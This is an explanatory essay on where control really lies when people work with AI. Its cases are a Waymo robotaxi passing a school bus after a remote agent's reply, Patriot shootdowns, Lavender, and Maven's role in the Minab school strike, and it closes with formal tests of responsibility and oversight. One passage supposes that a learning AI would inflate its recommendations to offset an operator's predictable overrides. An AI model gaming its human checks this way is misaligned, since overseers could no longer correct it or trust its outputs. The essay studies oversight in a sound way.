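Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has no drivers in its cars but employs people for remote assistance, which means answering queries sent by a car without driving it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened when an empty Waymo car came towards a school bus in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms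 out.

The car stopped, as Texas law requires, and was the first vehicle to do so. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The car's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still extended, and a vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

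There is a good case that the agent decided. The car was stationary before the agent answered and moved afterward. The answer was wrong, and "Yes" would presumably have kept the car where it was. The question was what Chiodo and colleagues call a real query, one whose answer can change what the program does. The agent had far more influence over this action than an operator who approves whatever a machine recommends.

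But the software, not the agent, determined when to ask and what to ask. It reduced a street full of traffic to one yes-or-no question that combined two, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "no" could answer either. The question also did not mention what the car would do next. An agent asked "Is it safe and legal to pass?" might have looked more carefully, or refused to answer from the images available. The software had already found enough reason to stop and could have kept the car still after the reply, but it treated the agent's "no" as enough to go.

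Waymo determined which questions the software could send to an agent, what the agent would see, how long the agent had to answer and how much weight the answer carried. The company had also known for months that its cars were passing school buses. In November 2025, a federal official asked Waymo whether it would stop operating at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the Austin school district had requested after documenting 19 incidents (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused, according to *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* by Koopman, a researcher in self-driving car safety. Koopman suggests that the company could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used online bus-tracking data to avoid buses.

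The agent gave the wrong answer that set the car moving, but Waymo and its software allowed one wrong answer to do that. How much blame the agent deserves depends on details the NTSB has not published, including the images on the agent's screen, how old they were and how long the agent looked at them. A clear picture of flashing lights would suggest the agent answered carelessly, but if the picture was blurred or taken from an angle that hid the stop arms, most trained people might also have said "No".

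Remote staff sometimes have less influence than this. Eleven days later, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit and slightly injured a nine-year-old who had run out from between stopped vehicles. The software braked without human help. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) mentions a remote agent, also in Novi, only after the collision, when the agent called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

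The NTSB's Austin investigation is still open, and the agency has not named a probable cause. Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### The school bus software fix

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses before the Austin agent said "No", and at least some did so for a different reason. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The company had designed its software to get out of the way of "priority vehicles", including school buses. In September 2025 it widely released an update that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on.

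The filing does not mention remote staff in these incidents. Engineers had given the software two goals, waiting for the bus and not obstructing it, and the update sometimes made it prioritize the wrong one. On a bus's camera, a car making this error would look much like the one in January. Only the company's logs record whether a car moved because of the software's calculation or a person's answer.

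Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo installed a fix that gave priority to staying stopped, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after November 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the regulator has not disclosed the total number of incidents, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

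The fix did not stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses, but these numbers leave open whether it made them do so less often. The faulty update was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next ten, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from 10 to 3. The fix may also have corrected the original fault but left others, such as wrong answers from remote staff. The query is an attempt to find out, not a finding of a defect.

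### Remote advice and remote driving

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The inquiry came from his office, not the Senate as a whole, and he favours tighter regulation. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) relies largely on what the companies chose to say. All seven use remote staff but refused to disclose how often those staff help the cars, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether a typical robotaxi needs help once a mile or once in a thousand miles.

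With remote advice, a person gives the car information, approval or guidance, but the car's software still controls the steering, brakes and accelerator. With remote driving, the person controls the car's movement directly. Most of the companies stressed that they use only remote advice. Tesla said its staff could also take control and drive a car at up to 10 mph.

Delay is more dangerous in remote driving than in remote advice, because each driving command depends on where the car is now. One study cited by Senator Markey's office found that a delay of 300 milliseconds, in which a car at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres, could make remote driving dangerous. Nobody has established a comparable limit for advice. Waymo reported average one-way delays of 150 milliseconds to staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds to staff overseas, who make up half its remote workforce and need only a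 local driving licence. Markey's office asks whether delay or an unlicensed agent could explain the Austin error. Neither seems very likely. The agent was in Michigan, and the bus had been signalling long enough for four vehicles to pass it before the agent replied, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter. A connection can be much slower than its average, though, and the NTSB has not said whether this one was.

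Every company also said its software would ignore dangerous advice. That is plausible when the advice contradicts something the software has clearly detected, such as a wall. But cars usually request help because the software has low confidence in its reading of the scene, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer. In Austin, for example, the software would have had no reason to request help if it had detected with high confidence that the bus's signals were active.

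Several companies said their cars will often pull over or otherwise stop safely if they lose contact with remote staff. Markey's office sees this as evidence that the cars depend on people. It could equally show that the software can keep a car safe without them, though stopping can sometimes cause harm. During a power cut in San Francisco, hundreds of Waymo cars stalled at junctions and blocked emergency vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*.

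### The cases that leave no record

Judging how well remote assistance works requires knowing how many questions agents answer, as well as how many they get wrong. Ten wrong answers about school buses in a year would be an error rate of 0.1 percent if agents answered 10,000 such questions, but 50 percent if they answered only 20. The companies have not released the number of questions, so even complete logs of every school bus incident would not be enough to calculate the error rate.

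How many failures come to light also depends on who is recording. Koopman points out that most of the reports came from Austin because its school buses carry cameras that catch illegal passing, whereas reports from Atlanta depended on people happening to see it. In October 2025, NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged it very likely that other similar incidents had already happened.

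A firm comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers would also need the number of stopped buses that each group met, including those where the car or driver waited. Five other vehicles passed the Austin bus that morning, and School Bus Fleet cites a survey that put illegal passes across the United States at about 39.3 million a year. But Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record around school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

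Successful interventions are even easier to miss. Uber's drivers may have prevented other collisions, which would not appear in accident reports. One Lion Air crew switched off the stabiliser motor in time, but investigators examined that flight only because the same plane crashed on its next one.

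## Who decides when AI helps select military targets?

Armed forces often have detailed records of their attacks, but they publish far less than the NTSB does, so outsiders reconstruct a strike from official statements, leaks and satellite images. More is known about how armed forces generally get from information to an attack, and AI can influence that process long before anyone approves a target.

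### From data to a strike

A simplified American version has six steps.

| Step | What AI may do | Who can stop it there |
|---|---|---|
| Collection: satellites, drones, radar and intercepts gather information | Pick out vehicles or buildings in images | An analyst who rejects a sighting |
| Fusion: staff combine the sources into one picture | Match sources and label sites | An analyst who doubts a label |
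| Nomination: staff propose a site as a target | List and rank sites | Staff who leave the site off the list |
| Review: intelligence staff and lawyers check the proposal | Summarise the evidence | A reviewer who objects |
| Approval: a commander authorises the strike | Suggest a weapon and a unit to fire it | The commander |
| Release: a crew launches the weapon | Guide the weapon | The crew, or anyone able to call the weapon back |

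The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of potential targets. Each entry has a reference number and an agency that must keep it up to date. Legal advisers review the nominated targets, and a three-star commander usually approves them, according to a former senior defence official. Staff can also carry out "target vetting", which checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on Los Angeles Times reporting, describes vetting as optional, although one former intelligence official considered skipping it unthinkable for strikes on the first day of a campaign.

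A mistake made at an early step can go uncorrected even when the people at later steps do their jobs well. If the database wrongly lists a building as a naval facility, the lawyer considers whether the law allows an attack on a naval facility, and the planner works out which missile would destroy one.

### The Patriot shootdowns

An air-defence crew may have to fire within about a minute of detecting a target. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's own, and that the battery's crew had fired in self-defence. The battery had received no friendly identification signal from the plane and lacked some of its communications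 equipment.

A human was in the loop, but the crew thought they were deciding whether to shoot down an incoming missile, and the software's label had largely determined the answer.

Ten days later, another Patriot battery killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes that a false ballistic missile track appeared on the system and an officer ordered the battery to ready its launchers. The officer had not ordered anyone to fire, but because someone had left the system in automatic mode, the order to prepare was in effect an order to fire, and the system launched as soon as it could.

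The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot was largely automatic and that crews had been trained to trust it. This approach made sense for a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, enemy missiles were rare and friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, so even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to kill someone on the same side.

### Lavender

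In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that Israel's army reportedly used in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point had marked about 37,000 people. One officer claimed to have spent around 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man.

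According to the officers, the army had checked a sample and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were there by mistake. Checking a target's sex would catch only the mistakes that involved women. Under this account, the officer who approved a target hardly affected who counted as a militant. That depended on the software and on whoever chose the rating above which it marked someone. One officer said the numbers changed with where the army set that threshold.

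The Israeli military denied this, saying it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict over what Lavender was, but both could be right about the checks, because an army can require an independent examination and an officer can still finish it in 20 seconds. Only records of what the officers looked at could show how common such brief checks were.

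### Maven and the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, relied on the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir makes for the US military. Maven began in 2017 as a project to search drone video for possible threats. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that it now combines radar, satellite images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture, lists targets by type and importance, and suggests which unit should attack and with what. After a strike, it can use damage reports to produce a new list within minutes. Anthropic's AI model Claude became part of the system in late 2024.

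American officials have confirmed much of this on the record. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, which ran the campaign, said in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. In *Written Statement for the Record*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley (2026), told a House subcommittee that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. Stanley also stated under oath in June that Maven had enabled US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. By then, Grok, an AI model from Musk's company xAI, was also in use within Maven.

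A more famous figure, of 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, has weaker support, and sources disagree about what it counts. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) says that the United States reportedly *selected* more than 1,000 targets in that time, ten times as many as it could process before Maven. The Decoder says that Maven, with Claude inside it, *suggested* roughly 1,000. People who selected 1,000 targets could have turned down 4,000 other suggestions or none, and the public figures don't show which is closer to the truth.

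### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had hit it with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, but satellite images analysed by the Post show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015. It had its own entrances by early 2016, and an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth by 2017.

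American officials have said very little on the record about this strike. ProPublica reported that President Trump blamed Iran on 7 March without giving evidence. Munitions experts identified a Tomahawk missile, a type Iran does not have, in a video of an explosion beside the school. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said only that the matter was under investigation. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the investigation had become formal by 12 March. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October.

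Everything else about how the school became a target comes from unnamed sources, and their account has grown over time:

- In March, officials told The New York Times that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. They thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error. One person told the Post that the building was on the list as a factory.
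- The Los Angeles Times later reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry.
- In July, three sources said that military leaders had held off ordering a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026). Just Security mentions reports from around the same time that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence.
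- In October, Bloomberg's sources, who had been involved in the internal review, said that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes summarises that report and notes that it did not describe the software as ordering the attack.

The March and October accounts can both be correct. The wrong label predated Maven's role in the war, and Maven could have passed it on to people who assumed somebody had checked it.

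### Was it human error?

Some of the sources deny that AI was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. That is a fair defence of the reviewers, but it also means that their approval added very little. Even a careful reviewer could have approved the target, because nothing in the information showed that it was a school.

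Critics argue that "human error" is too narrow a description. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) points out that verifying a target involves collecting, analysing and classifying information, so AI may have shaped the earlier steps even if a person made the last mistake. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the lawyer Marta Bo notes that planners can choose which datasets platforms like Maven use, and that the platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks. If Maven did use old data about the school, Bo argues, somebody had failed to configure it properly. That would also be a human error, but it would be made by the people who set up the system rather than the officer who approved the strike.

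Even without AI, staff using paper maps could have attacked the same building at Minab because of the same wrong label. The United States had been planning for a possible war with Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. It also seems unlikely that faulty image recognition was the cause. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, but nobody has reported that the software misread an image at Minab. People and software were apparently relying on an old image.

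AI might even have helped identify the school. The Decoder describes a proposal for software that would compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and send any discrepancies to a person. Journalists identified the school from public information, so such a check was possible.

The evidence so far suggests that the mistake began with people and an old database, and that the best chance of catching it was to check the target again before the war. Several people outside the approval process affected whether that check happened. After a 2022 plan, the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, according to Lawfare. But Bloomberg reported that such specialists did not assess the school, and it linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about their role. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command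 has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Maven's role is less certain. It may have moved the building up the list, made an old entry look newly confirmed, or only displayed what the planners already meant to attack.

### What the pace of targeting leaves out

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. This sounds like the 20 seconds of the Lavender reports, but that was the time one officer claimed to spend on one person. The 86 seconds is only the average gap between targets for a whole organisation. The time available for each review depends on how many people share the work:

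average review time = number of reviewers × hours each works ÷ number of targets

If 100 reviewers work 12 hours each, they can spend an average of 72 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. If staff had properly checked 800 of the targets in the months before, the same reviewers could spend six hours on each of the other 200. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building target lists before the war.

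But extra reviewers don't help at a step that only one person can perform. A commander who individually approved 1,000 targets in a 16-hour day would have just under a minute for each. The commander could avoid this by approving targets in groups, delegating some of them or approving them before the war. The public record does not show how the targets were approved, or even who approved the school as a target.

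Earlier checks also go out of date. Three people familiar with the American process told the Post that older targets may not have had updated vetting because of the campaign's speed and scale. A building could have had ten hours of careful study in 2013 and none in 2026, and its average review time would still be high. Somebody also had years to correct the school's entry, so a lack of time on the first day can't be the whole explanation.

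The reported tenfold increase over the period before Maven is more informative than the raw pace. If the number of staff stayed the same, the human time spent on each target must have fallen by about 90 percent. Some of that time was probably clerical. Stanley has said that commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems, and copying coordinates between them takes little judgement. Stanley testified in one place that the time fell "from days into seconds" and in another that it fell "from weeks to hours", possibly for different tasks, but neither figure distinguishes time saved on copying from time saved on thinking.

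### The records that would settle it

Investigators could learn much more about who decided to attack the school from records such as these:

1. The full history of the building's database entry, including who labelled it, when and from which images, and who reviewed it after 2019.
2. Maven's logs for the site, showing which data the planners had selected, whether the software warned that any of it was old, and whether it recommended the building or merely displayed it.
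3. What each reviewer opened and for how long, and whether any of it came from a source independent of the database.
4. Any request for vetting, newer images or a civilian-harm assessment, any warning about the intelligence, and the name of whoever turned it down.
5. The orders about pace, including how many targets commanders wanted by what time and how many reviewers they assigned.
6. The approval itself, and the number of other targets that the same person approved with it.
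7. How often people removed or changed recommended targets across the campaign, counting sites that never reached a commander, since leaving those out can badly distort an operator's measured share, as it did for Douer and Meyer's imaginary weapon.

Suppose the records showed that planners had put the building on a list in 2012, that Maven ranked it near the top in 2026, and that a commander approved it together with 300 others. In that case, the planners would have chosen the target, the software would have set its priority, and the commander would mainly have decided to act on the list. If the records instead showed that an officer had dismissed a clear warning about old images, that officer would have made a real choice, whatever Maven recommended.

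Such records may not exist. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, asked Central Command whether AI had caused an error in a strike in Iraq on 2 February 2024. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq that year, the Pentagon said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*.

Some in Congress want to change this. One Senate bill would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions, and another would require audit mechanisms for the most consequential uses of AI, but according to Just Security, the bills give little guidance on what those records must contain. In the House, an amendment from Representative Ansari (2026) called for a report on errors by AI tools and on whether any such tool had made tactical decisions without real-time human confirmation. That probably did not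 happen at Minab. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final call, and no source has claimed otherwise. Even if he is right, most of the list above remains unanswered.

### Rules on human judgment

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). They apparently spoke at the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The witnesses at that hearing came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions.

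Current American policy does not say how much human judgment is enough. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from an advocacy group, objects that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a ship's crew under missile attack cannot spend an hour reviewing a target as planners choosing a building weeks in advance can. But the directive could set a different minimum for each case, and without minimums, almost any approval can count as appropriate.

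The directive covers weapons, whereas Maven is planning software. A House defence bill would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, which one analyst called a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate's version would require "ultimate human responsibility", meaning that a commander or operator can supervise and stop the system, ensure its lawful use, and understand the context in which it operates. The requirement to understand the context comes closer to meaningful human control, a standard that many critics prefer, but Just Security notes that the Senate proposals do not specify how much time, information and independence a person needs. The Senate's version would also ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons. In the summer of 2026 the two chambers still had to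 agree on a common text.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) points out that international law already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. This duty applies whether or not they use AI. Governments have only begun work on more specific rules. In November 2026, after talks that began in 2014, they agreed at a UN arms conference in Geneva to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They did not decide whether to make the rules binding, which the United States and Russia have both resisted.

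Autonomous weapons are usually defined as weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. The New York Times reported in August 2026 that a drone guided entirely by AI had killed three Ukrainians, and rules on autonomous weapons could cover such a case. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, observes that decision-support systems also affect the role of humans in targeting. But if the rules keep to the usual definition, they will not cover a strike like the one in Minab, where a person apparently approved the target.

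## What tests would show where control lies?

A person controls an outcome to the extent that it would have been different if they had noticed, judged or wanted something different. A log showing that an operator approved a valve opening is weak evidence of who decided, because the valve might have opened anyway with another operator on shift. Logs can't record what would have happened otherwise, but investigators can work it out from a model of the system, or change something and watch the result.

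### Counting the changes

One test is whether the outcome would have changed if one party had acted differently. This test fails when there are more causes than necessary. Suppose a plant shuts its reactor down if at least two of the AI, the operator and a supervisor vote for it, and all three do. Changing any one vote would have made no difference, so by this test nobody caused the shutdown.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this result by finding the smallest number of other things, N, that would have to change before a party's action became decisive, or "pivotal". That party's degree of responsibility is 1/(N+1). In the 3–0 vote, one other vote would have to change before any party's vote became decisive, so each party scores 1/2. If the supervisor had voted against the shutdown, the AI and the operator would each have been decisive and scored 1, while the supervisor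 would have scored 0. The scores need not add up to 1. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that they match, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

Now suppose the operator always copies the AI. Changing the AI's vote would also change the operator's and prevent the shutdown, so the AI scores 1 and the other two still score 1/2. The recorded vote is 3–0 whether or not the operator copies the AI, so the measure gives the right answer only if somebody has already found out about the copying. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) makes the related point that a score can depend on which alternatives the model allows.

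The measure also helps little when an action needs everyone's consent. If the valve opens only when the AI recommends it and the operator clicks, both are decisive every time and score 1, even if the operator never looks at the screen. Douer and Meyer object that the measure leaves out chance and describes one known set of actions after the event, whereas a designer needs to know how much a person will contribute on average. The measure seems better suited to a single accident with several overlapping safeguards.

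### What each party could have known

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which also depends on what a party knew or should have known. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

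Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, apply similar ideas to people working with AI. They use a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes, along with random background conditions. A simple one for the reactor might be:

- sensor reading = true temperature + sensor error
- recommendation = a function of the sensor reading
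- operator's choice = a function of the recommendation and whatever else the operator sees
- valve opening = operator's choice

An analyst can find out what the operator contributes by replacing the third equation with "operator's choice = recommendation" and leaving the others unchanged. For a particular night, the analyst also holds the sensor error and other background conditions at that night's values.

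Qi and colleagues measure how blameworthy an arrangement is by how much it raises the probability of a bad outcome compared with an alternative:

blameworthiness = P(bad outcome with this arrangement) − P(bad outcome with the alternative)

For example, if the reactor overheats in 3 percent of runs when the AI consults the operator only about uncertain cases, and in 1 percent when the operator decides everything, the score is the difference, 0.02. If the difference is negative, the score is 0. The researchers then reduce the score if the arrangement saves money or time. The score concerns the choice to adopt the arrangement, and managers usually make that choice.

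They also classify individual errors by whether the human would have made the same mistake alone and whether the AI asked for help. They tested this on chest X-rays, with an AI that diagnosed pneumonia itself when it was confident and otherwise passed the image on.

| Would the human alone have made this error? | Did the AI ask for help? | Errors | Who is responsible, according to Qi and colleagues |
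|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 73 | The AI and whoever designed the rule for asking |
| Yes | No | 83 | The AI and whoever designed the rule for asking |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | The human |

The human took part in only 2 of the 158 errors. Responsibility in the second row is more debatable, because asking for help would not have changed any of those 83 results. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI and the designer responsible, because they think a responsible AI should always consider asking. That is a standard of conduct and doesn't show who controlled the outcome. Changing who made the diagnosis would have changed the result only in the 73 cases in the first row.

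The "human" in this test was a stronger image-recognition program, so the numbers illustrate the method but are not evidence about doctors. A real doctor might also judge an image differently after seeing the AI's opinion. To account for such reactions, *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) proposes a way to measure how much of an AI's effect on a patient passes through a clinician's response. In its example, an AI suggests treatments in intensive care, and the clinician can override them.

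### Who would change their policy?

These methods start with a list of the parties who might be responsible. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to find the decision-makers by experiment. It defines an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "open the valve wider when the vessel warms up". A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

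Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 percent of the time and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips in the wrong direction 25 percent of the time. The experiment has four steps:

1. List the variables, which here are the direction the mouse chooses, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. Identify the rule behind each one: the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual location of the cheese.
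2. Change one rule at a time, keep the others fixed and give the mouse time to learn. If the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse starts going left. If the ice usually sends the mouse the wrong way, it starts heading left in order to end up on the right.
3. Cut the links between variables to find out why the policy changed. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops adapting to the ice, so position was only a means to an end. If its choice no longer affects anything, it stops adapting altogether, so it had been adapting for the sake of the consequences.
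4. Label the mouse's choice as a decision and the cheese as its goal. If several decisions serve the same goal, assign them to the same agent.

In the chemical plant, control could lie with the operator, the AI or the engineers who designed it. Suppose the plant fits a new valve that works in reverse, so that a higher setting lets in less cooling water, and everyone receives a notice about it. The operator's approval is a real decision if the operator starts refusing the AI's recommendations, but not if the operator reads the notice and goes on approving them as before.

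The AI might learn from the results and reverse its recommendations without help, in which case the decision is at least partly the AI's. But if its training has ended, it will probably keep following the old rule and recommend higher settings as the vessel heats up, which will heat it further. The engineers would then have to retrain it to change that rule, so the agent is the AI together with the process that created it, which includes the engineers.

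Kenton and colleagues explain this with a thermostat. An existing thermostat would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. In 2022, Kenton and colleagues reached the same conclusion about most AI systems trained by trial and error. Some newer AI systems can read a notice about such a change and adjust what they do at once, so the test might give a different result for them.

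The parties in a system can adapt to each other. When a human can override an AI's actions, the AI's best policy depends on how the overrides work. If an operator always subtracted 5 percentage points from the AI's recommended valve opening, an AI that was still learning might start recommending 55 percent to get 50.

### The limits of the policy test

The procedure goes wrong if two parties share a goal. Kenton and colleagues describe a human and a robot that do, and the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent. It would do the same for an operator and an AI that both aimed only to keep the reactor at 180 °C. This result comes from how the last step groups decisions, so it doesn't prove that the hybrid system is a single decision-maker. The researchers treat it as a mistake to fix.

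If a decision is missing from the list of variables, the procedure may label whatever that decision directly affects as the decision instead. For example, a study that included the operator and the AI but not the manager who set the target temperature might attribute the manager's choice to the AI.

The procedure is guaranteed to find the right agents only under strong assumptions. Every agent must know about each change, respond in the best possible way for its own goals, and not switch between equally good policies for no reason. The experimenters must also be able to change each rule however they like. Real operators get tired and miss notices, so the procedure could classify them as non-agents, like the rock. No plant manager would fit a reversed valve to see who reacted, and if a plant overheats only once in ten years, nobody gets the repeated trials they would need to adapt. Experimenters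 would therefore have to run most of these tests in a simulator.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, add that *Discovering Agents* gives only a yes-or-no answer and does not define which variables count as rules, so two descriptions of the same system can give different answers. Their alternative measures how much better a supposed goal predicts a party's choices than random guessing does. For a choice between two options, the score ranges from 0 to about 0.69. A mouse that always heads for the cheese gets the maximum score, and one that does so 80 percent of the time scores 0.19.

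This graded measure can give a high score to an operator who approves every recommendation, which is a weakness when judging supervision. If an AI is right 99 percent of the time and a right choice is worth the same each time, that operator would score about 0.64 for the goal of choosing correctly, because approving is nearly always correct. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes behaviour only under the conditions in which it is measured, and suggest applying it after deliberate changes to the system.

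### Why override rates mislead

Companies that want a simpler measure might count how often operators override the AI. Suppose two operators each receive 10,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and each overrides 200.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 90 | 2 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 10 | 98 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 110 | 198 |

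Operators A and B both override 2 percent of recommendations. Operator A catches 90 percent of the wrong recommendations, while Operator B catches only 2 percent, the same as overriding at random. If both spread their overrides in the same way across the different kinds of recommendation, they would also get the same ResQu score when it is calculated only from the recommendations and the operators' choices.

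Changes in the override rate are just as ambiguous. If overrides fall from 2 percent to 1 percent, the AI may have improved or the operator may have stopped paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests also tracking how long each review takes. Two warning signs are reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays constant and reviews that take no longer for complicated actions than for simple ones. But an operator might also have become faster with experience, so timing can only suggest where to investigate.

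We can make the table only because we know which 100 recommendations in the example were wrong. A real company often doesn't know this, especially if nothing bad happened.

### Seeded errors

Testers know which recommendations are wrong when they seed the errors themselves. If an operator catches 18 of 20 seeded errors, the true catch rate is probably between 68 and 99 percent. That range is wide, but the test still easily distinguishes the two operators in the example. Someone who overrides 2 percent of recommendations at random has less than a 1 percent chance of catching three or more of the 20.

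Airports already run a similar test on a large scale. Software inserts X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives into images of real luggage and records whether the security officer notices. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that many countries require this. At many airports, under EU rules, officers who miss too many of the inserted images must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. Officers at the airport they studied detected 88 percent of the images on average.

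The researchers asked 51 of the airport's officers to rate 600 of these images for realism. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, they found that 34 percent looked unrealistic, for example because an object seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or because a gun lay where no terrorist would hide it. The figure was 65 percent for loose items in a tray and 8 percent for bags. An officer could therefore score well partly by learning to recognise fakes. Inserting fake threats also makes threats more common, which helps people detect them, so the 88 percent may be higher than the detection rate would be without the inserted images.

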